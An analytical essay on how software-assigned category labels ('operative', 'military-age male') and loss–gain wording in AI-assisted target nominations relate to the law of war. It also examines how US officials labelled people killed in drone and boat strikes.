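# Category labels and loss-gain framing in machine target nominations

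## What is a machine target nomination, and what counts as its framing?

A target nomination is a proposal that an armed force consider a named or described person, object or place for attack. In a machine target nomination, software has found the target in sensor data, assigned it to a class, or ranked it above others. A person still decides, at least formally, often from a short entry with a category such as "operative", an estimate such as "likely", a line about the danger and a line about the civilians nearby. Changing a word in that entry might change the person's decision.

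In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from Israel's reported practice since October 2023 that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can narrow the human role in legally significant decisions. They dispute the common description of these systems as mere aids to human judgment.

### From data to strike

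The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, matching weapons to targets, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment afterwards. The phases can overlap, and a target found at short notice goes through them quickly.

A target's path begins with the collection of satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence. An analyst picks out something that might be a target and opens an electronic folder on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development standards, requires a target to be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or a "virtual" entity such as a website. The target must also perform some function for the adversary, and attacking it must serve the commander's objectives and comply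 with the law of war.

Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, but only if the commander asks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies. They reserve vetting for targets at high risk of "mischaracterization" or with possible civilian as well as military uses. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. Validated targets go onto a list. The force's air, land and sea components nominate the targets on it that they want struck in a given period, and the commander approves a ranked version of that list.

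US doctrine uses the word "nomination" both when a target enters the process, with its folder nearly empty, and after validation. Software can contribute at both points, and a category assigned at the first can still be in the folder at the second.

Staff also estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an edition since replaced, sets out a method with five levels. At each level, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target, sized according to the weapon. If no known civilian object lies inside, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the area. The analyst estimates casualties only at the fifth level. A "low" result still allows some risk, because the threshold at the first three levels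 is a probability below 10 per cent of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as those in passing cars or walking down the street. A reviewer has to know the method to know what "low" leaves out.

This kind of condensing happens throughout. Folders are long, so targeting staff summarise them in briefs for mission planners. When a target turns up too late for the regular cycle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may describe it in less detail before the strike, and decisions made with less time depend more on the summary.

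### What the software contributes

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. One example is Israel's Lavender, which searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. The current American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It developed from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

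The fullest public account of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven puts many streams of intelligence on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts are responsible for confirming the labels. A user can then select a target, compare aircraft or other weapons, which the software ranks by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the attack from the same screen. Language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

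The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. CSIS holds that the speed does not reduce rigour or judgment, but the figures it gives are for output and staffing and include no error rates.

US forces used the system on a new scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that in September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one about every four minutes. The number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

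That rate doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a target, because many people review in parallel and US commands keep databases of targets prepared well before a war. There is no public count of how many of the 13,000 the software proposed first and how many it only helped to sort or to pair with a weapon. In the spring, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in the older campaigns in Iraq and Syria also remains classified.

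Most of the targets the White House listed were equipment and buildings. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These are category labels too, and a wrong one can be as deadly as a wrong label on a person. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. US officials have linked the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

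Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review a target package. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, said in the same article that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up this kind of error. A category label can easily contain such an assumption. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, writing in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, likewise wants analysts who know when to question the machine's recommendations.

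### An invented nomination

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine software that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. The nomination below is entirely invented. It follows that pattern and adds a category and a statement of the threat.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Operative |
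| Confidence | Likely |
| Expected civilian harm | Ten civilians live in the adjoining building; three of the ten will die |
| Threat statement | If he remains free, the man will help to fire rockets at a friendly base within days |
| Supporting evidence | Eleven calls in 30 days between the man's phone and a number attributed to a rocket unit; drone video of the man entering a warehouse on four nights; content of the calls unknown; no weapon visible |

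The last field, the evidence, records what sensors picked up and one earlier judgment, that the number belongs to a rocket unit. The entry would read the same if the man were a rocket engineer, a driver, a night watchman or a fighter's brother.

The label "operative" replaces all those possibilities with one and asserts something that no camera recorded. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains that sensors can detect what a target physically is but usually not what it does for the enemy, and that working out the latter may take "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". Since a lawful target must have a function, the most important part of the nomination is usually an inference. The word also doesn't settle the man's legal position, because "operative" is not a category in the law of war.

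"Likely" is another kind of summary, and it doesn't specify which claim is likely. The conclusion depends on the phone being the man's, the number belonging to the unit, and the calls concerning its work. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An analyst could therefore be right to call each link "likely" when the conclusion is almost as likely to be false as true.

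The frame is how the nomination describes the consequences of striking or not striking. Here it gives the number of civilians who will die and presents holding fire as a danger to the base. Someone could reword both lines without changing the evidence or the label.

Writers on military AI often use "framing" more broadly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the system has shaped "the framing of that decision" before a human authorises force. They mean everything the software does beforehand, including determining which targets reach the list. This is a serious concern, but it combines the choice of targets, the labels and the wording, which need different tests and probably different remedies.

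### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing states the same facts in two logically equal ways. The civilian-harm field could read "three of the ten will die" or "seven of the ten will survive". Suppose a commander would refuse the strike after reading the first version but approve it after reading the second. The man, the building and the rockets are the same in both cases, so the two decisions contradict each other and at least one must be a mistake, though the test cannot show which. An experimenter usually gives each version to a different, randomly chosen group. If the approval rates differ by more than chance would explain, some people were responding to the wording alone.

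The equality has to be strict. "Seven civilians will survive", with no mention of the ten, is a different and much vaguer statement.

Emphasis framing stresses some true facts over others. One version of the nomination might open with the rockets and mention the ten civilians only in an attachment, while another might do the reverse. Busy readers who skip the attachment would learn about a threat from the first version and a family building from the second, so they would probably tend to decide differently. That disagreement wouldn't show that they were irrational, because they would have different information. Even when both facts are on the page and only the order changes, a reader may reasonably take the order as a hint about what the analyst thought important.

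This is why only equivalence framing gives a clean test of irrationality, but emphasis framing is not necessarily less dangerous. A nomination that plays down the presence of civilians can lead a consistent commander to make a decision they would have rejected if all the relevant facts had been clear.

Changing the category label is generally not an equivalence test either. Calling a man an "operative", a "militant" or an "associate" makes a different claim about him, or at least a reader may reasonably think so. To make it an equivalence test, an experimenter would have to tell readers that the labels stand for the same criteria and have the same error rate.

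### Three reasons a label might move a decision

Suppose reviewers approve more strikes when the category field reads "operative" than when it is blank. At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications.

The label may add information. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men whose calls look like those in the invented nomination belong to the rocket unit. If software with access to further data labels 160 of those 200 as operatives, and wrongly labels 80 of the other 800, then 160 of the 240 labelled men are members. The label raises the chance that a man belongs to the unit from 20 per cent to 67 per cent, so a reviewer who ignored it would lose useful information. But if the software computed "operative" only from the calls and warehouse visits that the reviewer can already read in the evidence field, treating the label as a further fact counts that evidence twice.

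The reviewer may instead trust the label too much. One in three of the labelled men does not belong to the unit, so someone who reads "operative" as near certainty is far more confident than the software's accuracy justifies. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting automated advice that deserves more trust, is called algorithm aversion.

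Much of the legal writing on targeting assumes automation bias, but experiments so far give it uneven support. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises an experiment with two colleagues in which participants approved strikes more readily when the advice came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no automation bias.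 Both experiments used hypothetical targets, and the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for course credit, in conditions quite different from those of a targeting cell working through hundreds of strikes a day. Both also compared sources of advice, which is a separate question from how people respond to the word "operative", whoever wrote it.

The last possibility is that the word's connotations influence reviewers beyond what the evidence supports. "Operative" suggests training, secrecy and intent, none of which appears in eleven phone calls. Suppose the software instead attached the word "associate" to the same 240 men, with the same errors, and reviewers who knew this approved fewer strikes. Neither the information in the label nor their trust in the machine could explain the drop.

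Records of real strikes are little help in telling these explanations apart. Analysts presumably give the strongest labels to the men against whom they have the strongest evidence, so reviewers would approve "operatives" at a high rate whether they were weighing the evidence well or only reading the label.

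## Do the labels match the categories in the law of war?

Of six common labels, only "combatant" is a category in the law of war. The other five ("militant", "operative", "affiliate", "suspected terrorist" and "military-age male") can each apply both to people a force may lawfully attack and to people it may not.

### Whom a force may attack

The basic rule, called distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to always tell civilians from combatants and to direct their attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that the United States accepts this as customary law and that the rule applies to wars against armed groups as well as wars between states.

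A state's soldiers are the easy case because domestic law determines who they are and the enemy may attack them whatever they are doing. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), soldiers who are asleep or queuing for food remain lawful targets. The main exceptions are medics, chaplains and anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds).

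The law of war protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties that use this phrase don't define it, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five meetings of legal experts between 2003 and 2008 and then published its own reading, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). Under this reading, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be designed to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another. Planting a roadside bomb meets all three conditions, but buying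 or hiding weapons for some later use usually doesn't, because it doesn't cause the harm directly.

A civilian who plants a bomb loses protection while travelling to the site, during the act and on the way back, and then regains it. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Melzer defends it, arguing that even repeated participation isn't a reliable guide to what a civilian will do next. The Department of Defense rejects the revolving door and reads "direct part" more broadly, to include acts that effectively and substantially help an adversary sustain combat operations.

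The law of war's categories apply only in an armed conflict. Melzer notes that violence short of armed conflict remains a matter for law enforcement, even if terrorists or gangsters are responsible. Much of the dispute over recent US strikes on boats said to carry drugs is about whether an armed conflict exists.

### When does someone belong to an armed group?

Members of armed groups are harder to identify than soldiers because they often have no uniform or identity card and live among civilians. Membership matters because a force may lawfully attack members, like soldiers, even when they are asleep at home.

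The ICRC's test is whether the person has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the group that involves direct participation in hostilities. Commanders and fighters have one, as does a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before a first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not, nor do people who only smuggle, make or repair weapons outside specific operations. Melzer rules out basing membership on "abstract affiliation" or family ties because such criteria invite error and abuse.

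The argument for this test is that an insurgency, like a state, has civilian supporters and often a political or humanitarian wing as well as fighters. If supporting the cause were enough for membership, a large part of the population could become targets. Melzer does not extend the revolving door to fighters, because regaining protection between battles would give them a large advantage over soldiers, and armies might stop respecting the rules at all.

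The US test is broader. The Department of Defense accepts direct evidence of formal membership, such as an oath, a rank or a name on a membership list. Because groups hide such evidence, it also accepts indirect signs, such as entering a safehouse closed to outsiders, travelling along the group's clandestine routes, or travelling with its members in remote places. Someone can also be a functional member by following the group's directions, by fighting for it often enough, or by doing work like that of a state's combat, combat support or combat service support troops, the last of whom do jobs such as supply and transport. The Department reasons that a group can assign any member to fight at any time, whatever their usual job.

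Maddocks (2024), in *A Living Document*, finds this approach reasonable overall. She points out that under the ICRC's test, a man who makes roadside bombs for a group can remain a civilian, while a logistics soldier on the other side can be targeted at any time. But she objects that the US indicators are too broad. Where a group governs territory, residents may have little choice but to use its guesthouses and roads. Several indicators also come from court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay, and the power to detain someone is often broader than the power to kill them. The indicators could therefore create the opposite imbalance, in which people who help armed groups become targets while civilian contractors and officials who do similar work for an army remain protected.

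Her criticism is especially relevant to software. Phones and drones are good at recording where a man sleeps, which roads he takes and whom he travels with, but an oath or a place in a chain of command leaves much less for a sensor to detect. A program that looked for the US indicators would therefore tend to find the weakest ones most easily.

Neither text is binding law. The ICRC describes its guidance as an interpretation, and the Manual gives the Department's view. Careful lawyers who agree on every fact about a man can therefore disagree about whether a force may legally kill him.

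### Status, conduct and doubt

Rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom forces may use force, treat membership and behaviour separately. In status-based targeting, a senior official declares a group hostile, and forces may then attack its members without waiting for them to act. In conduct-based targeting, forces respond to a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. Maddocks criticises the Department of Defense for blurring this distinction when it justifies attacks on members by the "hostile intent" they share with their group, since in rules of engagement that phrase normally refers to conduct.

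The invented nomination of the man with eleven phone calls also blurs the line between status and conduct. Its category, "operative", suggests status, while its threat statement predicts that he will help to fire rockets within days. If he is a member of the rocket unit, a force may attack him without any such prediction. If he is a civilian, the prediction is not enough, because on the ICRC's account he loses protection only once he starts preparing or carrying out a specific attack. A commander may properly consider the threat statement when judging the value of the strike, but it can't make up for weak evidence of membership.

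Forces commonly also require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a target is lawful. That certainty has to cover the target's membership in a status-based strike and the act in a conduct-based strike. Matching a face or a phone to a name is not enough for either, because the man in the video may be the man on the list and still have been listed by mistake.

Positive identification can require more than the law does. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the Department recognises no fixed standard of evidence. The law instead has a rule for cases of doubt, in which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, says a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". The Department long denied that customary law contained any such presumption, arguing that a presumption might require more certainty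 than war allows and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* attributed this position to basic legal errors, including improper citation of sources.

In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed itself and now requires commanders to presume that a person is protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. Commanders must honestly believe that the target is lawful and take feasible precautions to verify this, such as checking the reliability of the underlying information and periodically reviewing approved targets.

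Under the presumption, a commander who acts in good faith and takes the precautions may attack despite "some doubt", and Britain applies its own version only where the doubt is "substantial". No one has attached a number to these phrases. Neither the Department nor the ICRC states whether a 51 per cent chance, as in the invented nomination, is enough. Melzer says the answer depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do.

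Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, welcomed it in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) as a better description of what American forces already did. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, objected in the same series. They point out that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" for persons. They add that the treaty rule applies only where there is doubt, while the Department has made the presumption a starting point for every attack. They worry that soldiers will hesitate, and they regard the rule's place in customary law as unsettled. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) found significant changes in the Department's reading of the law, but also confusion about how to implement them.

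This dispute makes only a limited difference to labels, because even the old text prohibited attacks based on speculation about a person's status. The revision added the example of a "military-aged male", a description that is speculative and insufficient without further information.

### Each label against the law

The table shows what would make each label true and what the legal consequences would be. The entries apply when an armed conflict exists and the person is not *hors de combat*.

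| Label | What must be true | Is the person then a lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Belongs to a state's armed forces or, in US usage, to an armed group engaged in hostilities | Yes |
| Militant | Fights for a cause or, in looser use, backs those who do | Only with proof of membership or current direct participation |
| Operative | Works for an organisation, in any role | It depends on the role and on the membership test |
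| Affiliate | Has some tie to a group | Not on that ground alone |
| Suspected terrorist | Someone suspects the person of terrorism | Not on that ground alone |
| Military-age male | Looks male and old enough to fight | No |

"Combatant" is a legal term with two meanings. In the strict sense, combatants are people who have a right to fight and whom the enemy may not prosecute for lawful acts of war. That right exists only in wars between states. The Department of Defense also uses the word for members of armed groups when the question is whom a force may attack, so a man can be a "combatant" for targeting and still face trial for fighting. A reviewer who reads the label learns that somebody has judged the man a lawful target under the law, but not on what evidence or by which membership test.

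"Militant" has no agreed legal meaning, and in ordinary use it can describe anyone from a gunman to a person with extreme opinions. Neither membership test covers people for their opinions, and even the Department of Defense distinguishes people integrated into a group from those who merely sympathise with its goals.

An "affiliate" may be tied to a group by choice, under compulsion or through a clan or family, and Melzer warns that such ties do not necessarily amount to membership. The US test allows more inferences from association, but an analyst would still need to show that the person is part of the group, formally or functionally. A cousin who lends the group a van is an affiliate in the everyday sense, but whether he is anything more depends on what the van carries and how often.

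"Suspected terrorist" is unusual because it can be true of an innocent man, as long as an analyst suspects him. "Terrorist" is also mainly a term of criminal law, and the usual response to a suspected crime is an arrest. To attack him under the law of war, a force has to show membership or direct participation, and the word "suspected" indicates doubt.

A camera can come closer to confirming "military-age male" than any other label, but this label has the least legal significance. It covers most of the shopkeepers and farmers in any town and leaves out women who fight. US officials' use of it in counting the dead from drone strikes has caused a long dispute.

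### The accountant

Suppose an armed group at war with the United States employs a bookkeeper. He works in an office in town and has never handled a weapon. He often phones commanders to ask for overdue receipts. "Operative" describes him accurately, and his call records might look much like those in the invented nomination.

A person who does only financial or administrative work for an armed group is a civilian under the ICRC's test. Melzer lists such support among the activities that do not make a person lose protection from attack, and it does not become a combat function even if someone does it every day for years. The person's workplace may still put them at greater risk of dying in an attack on something else.

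Under the US test, the accountant's status depends on who directs him and whose wages he pays, and the label "operative" doesn't indicate either. Armies have finance soldiers, and the enemy may attack them. If he takes orders from the group's military wing and pays its fighters, an American lawyer could reasonably find that he does the same job as those soldiers and is a functional member. But armies also rely on civilian clerks, who are protected from attack. If he mostly pays the staff of the group's schools and clinics, he looks more like one of those clerks.

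Suppose that one night he drives a load of ammunition to the front. The ICRC and the Department of Defense agree that he is taking a direct part in hostilities during the drive. On the ICRC's account, he regains protection once he is back at his ledgers. If he makes the drive every week as part of his job, he has probably acquired a continuous combat function, and a force may attack him at his desk.

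His classification also affects other strikes. Suppose the target is a commander who works in the next room. The attackers must count the accountant's likely death as civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage if he is a civilian, but not if he is a member of the group. Labeling him an "operative" could therefore lower the estimate of civilian deaths in another person's nomination.

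### The defence of shorthand

Defenders of these labels can fairly reply that nobody means them as legal findings. An operator with a screen full of possible targets needs a short label, and "operative" helps them decide which folder to open next. An informal word may even be safer than a legal one, since "combatant" would suggest that a lawyer had already ruled on the target. The legal decision comes later. In deliberate strikes, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, military lawyers review the intelligence to determine whether the people are lawful targets.

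This is a good defence if the lawyer sees the evidence along with the label. A lawyer who sees that the evidence is eleven calls of unknown content can ask what the man does for the rocket unit. If the file says only "operative, likely", the lawyer has to accept the analyst's judgment or send the file back, which is hard when a strike is minutes away. The problem gets worse if a second database copies the label from the first, because a later reviewer may treat the two matching records as two sources.

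Old labels are a particular problem under the US rules on leaving a group. The Department of Defense requires former members to show clearly that they have left, and the passage of time counts as evidence only alongside other signs. Maddocks warns that forces could rely on outdated intelligence, and that someone who still lives under the group's control may have no safe way to renounce it. If the accountant resigned three years ago and told only his employer, the database could still list him as an "operative".

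The defence also assumes that the later review is strong. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. Human Rights Watch criticises these changes. The changes make it riskier to rely on a later reviewer to check what a label means, though they do not prove that any lawyer has let an unfounded label through.

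## How have US officials used these labels in drone and boat strikes?

US officials label people before a strike to choose whom to attack, and again afterwards to record who died. The later labels draw less attention, but officials cite the resulting casualty count as evidence that they choose their targets well.

### Counting military-age males

In May 2012, the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) described how the Obama administration counted civilian deaths from drone strikes. It drew on interviews with three dozen of the president's current and former advisers. Citing several officials, Becker and Shane wrote that the method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". The only exceptions were men whom explicit intelligence proved innocent after their deaths. Airwars, which tracks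 civilian harm, understood the method to date from the Bush administration.

Officials defended the method as simple logic, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda figure, or in an area of known terrorist activity, were "probably up to no good". One official argued that al-Qaeda was too paranoid to let innocent neighbours ride in trucks carrying guns and bombs to the border. That is reasonable for trucks full of weapons, but a strike zone can also include a house or a roadside. Even in the truck, the argument only shows that a man was probably a fighter, but he was counted as one.

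Other officials objected at the time. A senior administration official put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits", but three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they didn't believe the number could be so low. Another official complained of "guilt by association" and said of the people doing the counting, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Obama had told the CIA to bring him any strike without "near certainty" of zero civilian deaths, but Becker and Shane concluded that this directive changed the programme little, partly because of the counting method.

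In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The report covers 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It counts 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths, so non-combatants make up between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. In a footnote, ODNI denied that officials deemed "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" to be combatants.

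The denial and the 2012 account could both be true. An agency could honestly deny counting all unidentified men as combatants if it counted nine in ten of them, or if it presumed every man was a combatant but changed the label when later intelligence showed otherwise. Becker and Shane described roughly the second practice.

ODNI also stated in the summary that its non-combatant range included deaths for which there was "an insufficient basis" for assessing that the person was a combatant. This is harder to reconcile with their account because it counts doubtful cases as non-combatants, the reverse of the 2012 rule. But ODNI did not explain how much evidence was sufficient, and that evidence might have included being a man near a known target. It also said that review methods had "evolved over time" but did not date the changes, so the CIA may have used the rule in 2012 and dropped it later.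 Neither document contains the written counting rule or a list of strikes with the evidence on each person killed, and the dispute will probably remain unresolved until the government releases the rule or such a list.

ODNI's explanation for the gap between its figures and outside estimates is partly plausible. The government had intelligence from intercepted calls, drone video and informants that outside researchers lacked, and armed groups do spread false claims about who died. So the government could have known that a man villagers described as a farmer had been giving orders to fighters. Outsiders cannot test how often that happened.

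### Where the category came from

The political scientist Sarah Shoker traces the category of "military-age male" in *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021). American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced enemies who wore no uniforms, so they used sex and apparent age as a rough guide to risk. Shoker describes the resulting group as neither clearly civilian nor clearly combatant. Its members were not automatically targets, but they lost some of the benefit of the doubt that women, children and old men received. The practice then spread from ground operations to drone surveillance, where an analyst viewing footage taken from several kilometres up can guess at little else about a person.

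During the assault on Fallujah in November 2004, US troops let women and children leave the city but turned back males between about 15 and 55. The operational argument was that insurgents were overwhelmingly men and could escape among the refugees. Commanders made a similar case for searching men first at checkpoints and recording their fingerprints and irises, since soldiers have limited time and checking everyone equally would waste most of it.

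This argument depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a district has 20,000 adults, half of them men, and its only fighters are 200 of those men. Knowing that someone is a man raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. That may be enough to decide whom to search first, since an innocent man loses a few minutes, but it is nowhere near enough to decide whom to kill or to conclude that a dead man was a fighter.

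### Signature strikes and "enemy killed in action"

A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern, whereas a "personality strike" targets a known individual. MERIP, a Middle East research group, quotes a description of signature strike targets as "groups of men" with characteristics associated with terrorist activity, so sex was already part of the pattern.

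Officials debated named targets in Yemen and Somalia at length before Obama saw them. More than 100 officials met by video every week or so to examine suspects' biographies, and approving a name could take five or six sessions. Becker and Shane report that one participant challenged the label "facilitator" by asking what a suspect had to do to earn it, and whether opening a gate for someone would be enough.

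In a signature strike, nobody knows who the man is, so reviewers can't ask that about him and can only ask whether the pattern is a good one. State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA's patterns were too loose. One senior official repeated a joke that the agency would think three men doing jumping jacks were a training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb makers or farmers.

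Officials who wanted signature strikes could point to their results in Pakistan, where, according to Becker and Shane, they killed many terrorist suspects whose presence CIA analysts had not been sure of beforehand. Obama at first refused to allow such strikes in Yemen, but within two years he let the military attack unnamed suspects there in what were now called Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes. Officials said the criteria were tighter and required evidence of a threat to the United States, but they kept the details secret.

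The label "enemy killed in action", or EKIA, became public through *The Drone Papers*, a set of leaked military documents that The Intercept published in October 2015. Some of the documents concerned Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, 35 of whom were the intended targets. Over one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. The person who leaked the documents told The Intercept that the military recorded unidentified men killed in a strike as EKIA unless evidence later showed they were not fighters.

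The casualty figures come from the military's own slides and are strong evidence. The evidence for the default rule is one anonymous person's account, though it closely resembles what other officials had told Becker and Shane about the CIA. The slides do not show how many of the unintended dead were civilians. Commanders often travel with armed men, so some of those killed beside the 35 targets were probably fighters. But whoever entered "enemy" for an unidentified man did so without anyone having determined that he was one.

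### Three tallies for Pakistan

Three organisations kept public databases of the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, relying heavily on press reports. Their death counts largely agree. New America, a Washington think tank, counted 2,366 to 3,702 deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London counted 2,515 to 4,026, which is less than 10 per cent higher at both ends of the range.

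They disagree much more about how many of the dead were civilians. The Long War Journal, which follows jihadist groups, counted about 160, New America counted 245 to 303, and the Bureau counted 424 to 969.

Part of the difference comes from how each database treats people whose status is unclear. The Long War Journal divides the dead into militants and civilians. New America has a third category, "unknown", with 211 to 328 people. Counting all of them as civilians would raise New America's civilian total to between 456 and 631, well inside the Bureau's range. This reclassification would remove most of the apparent disagreement between the two databases without any new information about the strikes.

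The databases also drew on news reports that often took the word "militant" from unnamed Pakistani or American officials, because few reporters could reach strike sites in Pakistan's tribal areas. Researchers who copied the word were partly copying the officials' classification, so a low civilian count in such a database is weak evidence that a low official count is correct. The Bureau reduced this problem by sending its own researchers to investigate some strikes, but they relied on local witnesses, who could be mistaken or biased by their loyalties.

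### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that officials said were carrying drugs, and in October they extended the attacks to the eastern Pacific. A strike on 5 December 2026 brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts a 30 November strike as the 73rd that the military had disclosed, which makes the December strike the 74th.

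Death counts differ slightly, partly because some people are lost at sea. In January 2026, US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, told The Intercept (2026) that it had caused "123 narco-terrorist deaths". That total included nine people searchers had failed to find.

"Narco-terrorist", the usual word in public announcements, has no meaning in the law of war. A "designated terrorist organization", or DTO, is a group on a list that the administration has not published. *‘Enemy KIA’* (Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the list had 24 cartels and criminal organisations. Just Security's *Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025) cites reporting that the list includes groups the administration has not publicly designated. Many announcements don't name the group, so nobody outside the government can check whether the dead had any connection to the group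 targeted.

The first boat strike killed 11 people, and officials described the target in three ways. President Trump called the people "positively identified Tren de Aragua Narcoterrorists", referring to a Venezuelan gang. In his report to Congress two days later, Trump described only the vessel, which officials had "assessed to be affiliated" with an unnamed terrorist organisation. In later classified briefings, according to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, the military counted one member of a DTO on board and ten "affiliates". Two officials who received those briefings found the explanations vague, but had the impression that someone might count as an affiliate after little more than a conversation with a member.

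These are very different claims. Evidence that a gang uses a boat doesn't establish that everyone on it belongs to the gang, and by that loose standard an affiliate could be a cook or a paying passenger. Southern Command told The Intercept that every narco-terrorist killed was "an affiliated member" of a DTO, which doesn't distinguish the ten affiliates from the one member. Airwars' *Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a spokesperson for the command was describing the targets as narco-terrorists and "their enablers".

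### What officials told Congress

In October 2025, Pentagon officials briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept that the officials did not claim to know everyone they had killed (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*). By her account, they said they did not need to positively identify the people on the boats and only had to show "a connection to a DTO or affiliate".

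Not knowing a man's name doesn't by itself make an attack on him unlawful, but being in a speedboat is much weaker evidence of membership than wearing a uniform. The standard Jacobs described also allows a connection to an affiliate, so a man could become a target because he is connected to someone who is only connected to the group.

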